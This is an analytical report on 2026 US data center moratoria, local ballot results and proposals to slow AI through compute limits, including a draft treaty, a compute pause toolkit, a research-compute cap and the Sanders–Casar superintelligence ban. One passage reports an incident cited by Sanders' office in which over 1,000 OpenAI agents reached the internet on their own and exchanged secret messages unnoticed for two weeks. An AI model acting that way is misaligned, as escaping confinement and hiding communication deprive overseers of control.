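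By July, 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, but counties and towns had adopted most of the limits in force, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Four Indiana counties had moratoria by April, but none had data centers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues knew of only early-stage plans there.

Even if a county has no data centers and its moratorium stops no current project, the moratorium removes a site where a developer might have built later. This matters little while developers have many other sites to choose from.

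### What voters decided in November

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts 41 local contests on November 3 and six earlier in the year. Voters took the restrictive side in 46 of the 47. News reports have often said that voters passed 46 measures restricting data centers, but 13 of the 40 restrictive results in November were defeats for measures that favored data centers, so voters passed only 27 restrictive measures that day.

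| Result on November 3 | Type of measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 |
| Approved | Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved | Public vote required for certain large projects | 2 |
| Approved | Zoning rules | 2 |
| Approved | Financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 |
| Approved | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
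| Defeated | Non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Defeated | Rezoning, permission or terms for a particular site | 6 |

Only 20 of the 40 results ban or pause construction, and nine have no legal force. In the one exception to the pattern, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a requirement to review certain developments, including data centers.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 data center measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centers using more than 25 MW, and five approved broader bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Illinois, which like Ohio has more than 200 data centers, had seven measures, all of them non-binding.

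A few votes affected large projects directly. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezoning measures for what Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes as a $6 billion data center. Janesville voters required a public vote on any project costing more than $450 million at the site of a proposed 800 MW campus. The measure doesn't ban the campus, but the developer would have to win a local election to build it.

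### The effect on capacity so far

Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that moratoria had removed "roughly nothing" from the data center capacity due in 2026. The projects that local opponents stopped usually had no equipment on order and no grid connection. SemiAnalysis had barely changed its 2026 forecast in six months, and had revised its figure for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves by about 1%.

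Even if that forecast is right, it is a weak test of moratoria, because a data center due to open within the year usually has its main permits already, and a pause on new permits can't do much to stop it. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it can take more than four years to go from buying land to finishing a data center. If local limits have a large effect, it should appear mainly in 2028 and later.

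Their article also came out before New York's order and the November elections. Because of the election results, SemiAnalysis delayed 5.8 GW of US capacity in its forecast. Losing that capacity permanently would set the global build-out back by about a month. The forecast depends on what newly elected officials may do, and many of the laws SemiAnalysis expects don't exist yet. Still, it is a clear change from June, when SemiAnalysis treated moratoria as negligible.

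### The New Mexico campus

Ordinary permits can delay a project longer than a one-year moratorium would. The clearest case is the campus that Oracle and the developer STACK planned for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. SemiAnalysis now expects it to get its first power in 2029 instead of 2027.

The developers planned to generate electricity on site with gas turbines split between two small power networks. A network that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year would face a stricter review. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the two networks could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and judged the requested limits too close to the threshold to enforce. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the officials ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July.

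Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells that would emit only about 37 tons a year. But the pipeline that would supply gas to the fuel cells had lost its route across state land in March, and federal regulators then demanded a full study of alternatives. The pipeline company told the regulators that no workable route existed.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say organized opposition slowed every step. The effect of the opposition alone is hard to measure, because the emissions limits and the lack of a pipeline route would have caused problems anyway. But opponents made these problems harder to resolve quickly, and the project's schedule depended on quick approvals. The delay also came from state and federal agencies applying existing rules, so it would not appear in a list of data center moratoria.

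### How developers get around local limits

Large developers usually hold land in several places. When a project looks likely to lose a vote, they often withdraw it beforehand so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. They then move to a friendlier county, or to old industrial or unincorporated land that needs fewer approvals. The town that objected avoids the data center, but global AI compute ends up lower than it would have been only if the move takes time or the developer can't find another site.

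Developers in New York can also avoid the order by redesigning a project to stay below 50 MW. They can't do this by splitting a campus into adjoining facilities, because the order counts those as one data center. Replacing a 1 GW campus with 49 MW data centers would therefore take at least 21 non-adjoining sites. That is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to train one model on a single huge machine, but a smaller one for a company that serves users from many locations. The legislature's 20 MW threshold would make splitting much less practical.

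A limit set in megawatts also gets weaker as chips become more efficient. At the recent rate of improvement, a 49 MW data center could hold about 2.7 times as much compute in three years as it can now.

On-site power helps developers avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take seven to ten years in some cities. It also weakens any limit that works through the electricity company, such as a refusal to connect new sites or a higher rate for data centers. But gas turbines need air permits and fuel, as the developers in New Mexico found. In New York, on-site turbines could make a state environmental permit necessary, which would bring the project under the order.

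Developers can also offer communities more benefits. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it back to the city for $10 a year. Hochul's order directs a state agency to help towns negotiate similar benefits, including money for infrastructure and agreements on local hiring. If that process works, New York's pause will raise developers' costs but lead to few outright refusals.

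### When local limits could add up

Relocation works only while enough places remain open. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund told Inside Climate News that separate rules for each municipality can shift what is allowed from one area to another. If many jurisdictions restrict construction at once, developers have fewer places to go and more competitors for each site. The lost capacity depends on three quantities:

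capacity lost = capacity planned in restricted areas × share that still needs approval × share that can't move in time

A halt in all 13 states that SemiAnalysis studied before the November elections would put about 40 GW of the capacity due in 2028 at risk. The table compares that extreme case with the limits described above, assuming that the world's stock grows 2.5× a year:

| Case | Capacity lost | Share of the world's additions that year | Delay to the world's stock |
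|---|---|---|---|
| New York's whole pipeline | 1 GW | 2% | 5 days |
| Delays that SemiAnalysis forecast after the elections | 5.8 GW | 12% | 1 month |
| One-year halt in 13 states, half the projects move | 20 GW | 25% | 2 months |
| One-year halt in 13 states, no projects move | 40 GW | 51% | 5 months |

The last two rows are based on the United States adding 62 GW in 2028 and keeping its recent 78% share of the world's new compute, which means the world adds about 80 GW. All the delays are on the high side because they are calculated as if the capacity were lost for good, although a temporary halt would postpone much of it, and as if nobody installed the unused chips in other countries or in existing buildings.

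A halt on that scale is unlikely soon, but political support for limits is broad. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reports that Gallup found 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area. A Gallup poll published in May found that more than 60% of Republicans were opposed. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* reports that more than 300 bills related to data centers had been filed nationally.

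The location of restrictions matters more than their number. A one-year pause in Virginia would affect a market 17 times as large as the one that includes New York. Ohio may be the state to watch, because Columbus is one of the country's larger data center markets and opposition is strong. Campaigners there sought a ballot measure to ban data centers above 25 MW statewide, which required 413,487 valid signatures by July. The measure wasn't on the November ballot, but in an October poll 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

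According to MultiState, which tracks state policy, 23 states allow citizens to put measures on the ballot. Its *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that successful restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity. That is plausible for statewide measures in large markets, but much less so for the town-level bans that voters approved in November.

Lasting rules on electricity may affect more capacity than temporary bans, but their effect depends on whether they change the price or the supply. One law New Jersey passed in July creates a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). Higher rates alone are unlikely to stop many AI projects. A 1 GW data center running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so even a very large increase of ten cents per kilowatt-hour would add about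 $880 million a year, or about 1.5% of the $60 billion it costs to build and equip the site.

A rule that makes a developer wait for new power plants or transmission lines could slow construction far more, because developers can't always shorten the wait by spending more. Some rules on grid connections mainly remove projects that would never have been built. After Texas began requiring proof of control over a site and a study fee of at least $100,000, speculative requests slowed.

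### What the limits are meant to do

Most of these limits are meant to protect residents, and any effect on AI progress is incidental. New York's order cites the cost of grid upgrades as a main reason for the pause. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the November votes in a speech calling for a ban on superintelligence, but few of the voters had been asked about how capable AI should become.

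The aims of these rules affect what they cover and when they are lifted. New York's limit depends on electricity use and exempts research facilities, including the state's own AI computing consortium. A law meant to slow AI research would probably cover those facilities. Developers can address many local complaints without building less, by paying for grid upgrades, recycling water or choosing a site farther from homes. A town may then lift its restrictions because they have achieved their purpose, even if developers build as much compute as before.

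## What proposed limits on compute would change

Voters who opposed data centers mostly wanted to protect their own communities, but researchers and some members of Congress have proposed limits meant to slow AI itself. Most of these proposals restrict what companies may do with their chips, so the world's total compute could keep growing. A quota on chip production or a national ban on data center construction would slow that growth directly.

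The choice of what to limit also affects what happens when the limit ends. If a law caps only the size of training runs, chips accumulate in the meantime and developers can catch up quickly. If it caps chip production, the industry has to expand its factories and suppliers before developers can catch up.

### A treaty that caps training runs

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that superhuman AI would most likely cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out the treaty's text. It would halt progress toward superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.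 The main limits are:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any smaller training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips together or linking them | More than 16 H100e | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is a low limit. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 500 times as much compute, and developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because better methods get more out of the same compute every year.

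The limit on clusters makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. At half their peak speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries would join later, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

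Members would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips, but inspectors would monitor the chips with cameras and by measuring power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they couldn't tell what a site was doing, its chips would have to stay off. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it started.

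A member could also request a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site, with access within 24 hours. The council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Both countries would still have their own satellites and spies. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100e, but that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

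The treaty would also restrict research into much more capable or efficient training methods and into better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers.

Chip factories could keep running under monitoring. The council could limit annual production to replacements for old chips plus a "modest expansion", but it wouldn't have to, and the draft doesn't give a number.

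### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of tools for stopping training runs above a certain size. It cites limits from other proposals, 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster, but doesn't set its own. At the H100's 8-bit speed, a cluster at that limit would have about 50,000 H100e, less than 5% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

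For each tool, Al Ramiah and colleagues consider who sets the rule, what makes people follow it and how inspectors check afterward. The main tools are:

| Tool | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware FLOP cap | A sealed processor beside the chip counts operations and stops the chip at a limit | Needs years of research, and developers could split one run into many small ones |
| Offline license | Each chip has a compute budget and stops until a regulator renews it | Software versions could be ready within a year, but users might forge licenses |
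| Fixed set of chips | A chip can exchange data quickly only with a limited group of other chips | Developers are learning to train models over slow connections |
| Chip registry | Makers register every chip, and owners report each transfer | Factories make millions of chips a year |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of compute and why | Doesn't cover companies that own their chips |
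| Production quota | Governments license a set number of chips each year | Chipmaking countries have to agree on the number |

If a training run is split up, each sealed processor could pass along a digital receipt with its results, and an inspector could add up the receipts to see how much compute went into the finished model. The weakness of fixed sets may be harder to overcome. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which a model trained almost as well with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

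Only the production quota would directly limit the world's compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare it to the quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. They suggest that the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, among others, could divide up a global limit, with an international body checking factory records. China isn't on their list, but that might not matter much at first, since Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia and a quota at TSMC would limit nearly every chip designer other than Huawei.

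### A cap and tax on research compute

Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would instead limit the compute that each AI company uses for research and development. Calero isn't sure that a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, but wants governments to have a good method ready. The proposal has three layers:

- a hard cap on a company's total research compute each year
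- a tax that rises as a large company approaches the cap
- a separate cap on single training runs, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one

The cap suits dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a company losing control of its AI, while the tax suits harms that grow gradually, because companies can still do the most valuable work if they pay. A company could earn a higher cap by convincing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely. To slow job losses, Calero suggests a separate tax on using the most capable AI systems.

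It makes sense to target research because final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to the one estimate available for OpenAI. If a law capped only those runs, developers could still use the rest to look for better methods. In the AI Futures Project's model, cutting a developer's research compute by 90% makes progress about six times slower.

Calero gives no numbers for the caps or tax rates. Regulators would rely on each company's internal records and could check them by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the company's total. A dishonest company could label its experiments as customer use or split itself into several firms. A single large training run would be harder to disguise, which is another reason for the separate cap.

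One government could impose these limits alone. Calero thinks acting alone would make sense for the United States only if its lead over China grew, and that otherwise the country would need an international agreement. The limits would affect only the leading companies, so smaller rivals could catch up.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI systems based on their capabilities. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has safety rules in place. The summary contains no compute threshold. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

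A bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would require developers to submit plans to an agency before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design weapons of mass destruction.

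The ban's scope could depend heavily on how the bill defines superintelligence. The official summary includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while Roll Call describes the ban as covering AI that exceeds it. OpenAI had just released Astra when Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as human-level general AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the ban includes AI that only matches human performance, it might cover Astra, which is already on sale.

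The bill needs approval only from Congress and the president, though it would also direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office justifies the pause by citing an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

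### Whether total compute would grow more slowly

Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a more direct limit, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes an AI safety law. It would also place restrictions on chip exports to countries without such laws, making it harder for companies to move their projects abroad.

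| Proposal | What it mainly limits | Numerical limit | Effect on total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs and AI research | 10^24 FLOP | Probably much slower growth, mostly through lower demand |
| Compute Pause Button | Training runs | None | Slower growth only if governments use the production quota |
| Calero's cap and tax | Research compute | None | Small at first |
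| Sanders–Casar bill | What AI can do | None | Uncertain |
| Data center moratorium bill | Construction and upgrades | Zero | Much slower growth while it lasts |

The treaty would remove much of the reason to buy more chips, even though it doesn't require cuts in chip production. Companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year partly because they expect much better models. Demand for existing models could still keep growing, especially as businesses find new uses for them. The restrictions on chip research would also slow the gains in compute per dollar, so growth in compute would depend mostly on spending.

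A cap on research compute would affect a smaller part of the market. The five largest frontier developers used a little under 40% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, including the chips that served their customers. Under a cap, they could move chips from research to serving customers, or rent fewer chips and leave the rest to other companies.

A national construction ban in the United States could have a larger effect than either, because the country now receives about 78% of new AI compute. If a one-year ban stopped all of those additions and no other country took the chips, the world's stock of AI compute would fall up to eight months behind where it would otherwise have been.

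### How overhang builds up

Overhang is unused room for progress that builds up under a limit. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it by how much larger a training run the leading developers could do if the law allowed it. The table compares four limits that each last three years, assuming that the world's stock of compute would otherwise grow 2.5× a year:

| What the law stops | Stock at the end, compared with the start | What developers need to catch up |
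|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Up to 16× | Time to prepare and carry out larger runs |
| New data centers | About 1×, plus any chips in storage | Buildings and power, which take one to two years |
| Growth in chip production | 2.8× | New chip factories, which take three to five years |
| All chip production | 1× | Working production lines, then new factories |

With a cap on training runs, companies can keep buying chips to serve customers and run small experiments. If methods also improve 3× a year, a developer that keeps pace with the market would have about 16 times as much compute after three years, and its methods would be 27 times as efficient. If the cap then ended, the developer could begin a run with about 420 times the effective compute of its last large one, and AI could make three years' worth of progress in months.

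Limits on chip production leave less overhang, but still some, because researchers would keep finding better methods and designers would keep improving their chips. If designs improved 30% a year, the first chips made after a three-year freeze would do about 2.2 times as much work per dollar as the last chips made before it. Chipmakers could also speed up the recovery by using wafers that would otherwise go to phone chips, as they do now.

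AI Impacts expects that developers would only partly catch up after a pause. A developer learns from each large run how to do a larger one, so skipping several sizes probably wouldn't go smoothly. AI progress also leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up research. A long pause would weaken all of these effects. Calero adds that hardware improves partly because factories produce so much of it, so several years of weak demand would slow hardware progress too. A six-month pause would be too short for that to matter.

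Overhang is a problem only if the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way around it. A limit might end suddenly because the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country's breakthrough. AI Impacts therefore prefers a ceiling that rises gradually or is replaced by safety audits. The Sanders–Casar pause would lead to a system of approvals, which could prevent a sudden rush if the agency applied its rules strictly.

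The limit becomes harder to enforce as the overhang grows. The forbidden level of compute gets cheaper to reach every year, so more companies and countries can afford it, and each gains more by breaking the rules.

### Why the timing of a pause matters

Calero argues that a short pause would gain time now but add none during the "critical window", the period just before AI reaches a dangerous level. Preparation is most useful in that period because researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

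Suppose the window covers a tenfold increase in effective compute, which grows 7.5× a year by default. Developers then pass through it in about 14 months. If a six-month pause ends before they reach the window, they still take 14 months to pass through it, or 8 if they make up all the lost time inside the window. If a limit halves the growth rate throughout the window, they take 27 months. Similarly, in the AI Futures Project's model, a later freeze adds more time between the automated coder and superintelligence.

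Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so waiting for the right moment could mean missing it. A late start would also make control harder, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to restrict running it as well as training new ones, and by then there will be more chips in more places.

Calero accepts that a full pause could be right if the danger appears suddenly or without warning. Recent progress makes this a serious concern, because METR's time horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double more than three times if a government took a year to respond to a warning.

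### Rivals, better methods and hidden chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, another developer might catch up within a couple of years. AI Impacts warns that very strict US rules could also drive companies abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement, but argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

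This objection is strongest against limits on training and research, which apply only to companies within a government's reach. It is weaker against a chip quota, because nearly all leading designers depend on TSMC and ASML. Export controls already restrict Chinese companies' access to the best chips. Still, a Chinese developer with fewer chips than an American one might overtake a company that had stopped completely.

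Better methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the results of today's largest known run in less than six years. If they cut it to a sixth each year, that would take about three and a half years. Even at the slower rate, the treaty's 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 after two and a half years to keep up. Progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold.

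Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever tests show that developers can do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such efficiency gains. Calero considers the drawbacks of that too great and would restrict only the compute available for the research, but admits that companies could still learn from published work and from one another.

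Inspectors would also have to find chips they don't know about. Smugglers brought an estimated 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, enough to fill more than 41,000 clusters of the largest size the treaty would leave unmonitored. Worldwide inspections would provide better information than today's export controls do, but inspectors would still have to find hardware on this scale.

Even perfect inspections wouldn't stop a country from openly leaving the treaty. A million H100e running at 40% of peak speed could repeat the largest known training run in about a week. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the chips and their supply chain would lengthen this to a decade or more. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and instead rely on other members to step in quickly. A limit on chip production would provide some of the same protection, since a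 country that broke the rules would start with fewer chips.

### The case against any slowdown

President Trump sees AI as a race that the United States has to win. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. On this view, even an international agreement is a bad idea, because the leading country would lose the most from it.

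Some opponents also think companies can manage the risks themselves. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown, and that other tech leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

A slowdown would also delay medical and scientific advances, especially if it came from limits on chips or data centers, which affect useful and risky AI alike. Calero gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is valuable to scientists without posing much risk. The treaty would let people keep using existing models and would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But Scher and colleagues concede that it would prevent some of AI's benefits, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the US lead.

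Slowing AI could slow safety research, because more capable models can help with it and some companies hope that AI will eventually do most of it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough for this work. A related objection is that societies usually deal with dangerous technologies by adapting and building defenses. Scher and colleagues respond that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may be much easier to carry out than to stop.

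The treaty would give governments broad powers to monitor chips and researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues respond that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Calero mentions a similar worry, that building the machinery for a slowdown in advance might lead governments to use it even when it's the wrong tool.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI outperforms people at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero has little reason to accept the treaty's drawbacks.

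### Where companies and governments stood in autumn 2026

AI companies had begun to support a slowdown well before the autumn. In June, New Vision's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which is a weaker position than the headline suggests. Anthropic said in CNA's report under the same headline (2026) that a real pause would require major companies in several countries to stop together under rules that everyone could verify.

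In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). The signers wanted safety and security measures to catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

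On September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). European tech leaders, including one of Anthropic's regional heads, joined the call later that month. *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* (Forsdick, 2026) describes their position.

BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reports that the heads of leading AI labs called for a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for something milder, saying that "pacing" AI did not mean stopping it and that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would make the companies' work easier to check but wouldn't limit their compute.

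*Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Geo News, 2026) lists competition, the US government's reluctance and tensions between countries as obstacles to a slowdown. Several leaders had made their support conditional on what others did. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in January that he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

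The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors unveiled it on September 23, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". A rival bipartisan bill would only have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents, Common Dreams reports.

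Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on September 24 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but experts criticized the summit for failing to achieve a breakthrough (The News International, *US, China agree on AI 'communication channel' after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Analysts told ABC News that the two countries share the risk but continue to compete (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). A channel for reporting incidents is far less than the inspections a treaty would need, although it could help build trust. In November, the US government tightened its chip controls on China again.

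Giella reports that about two thirds of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown, but Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control if AI could improve itself without limits.

None of this had visibly slowed Anthropic's or OpenAI's spending on compute, which was still growing at least threefold a year in November.
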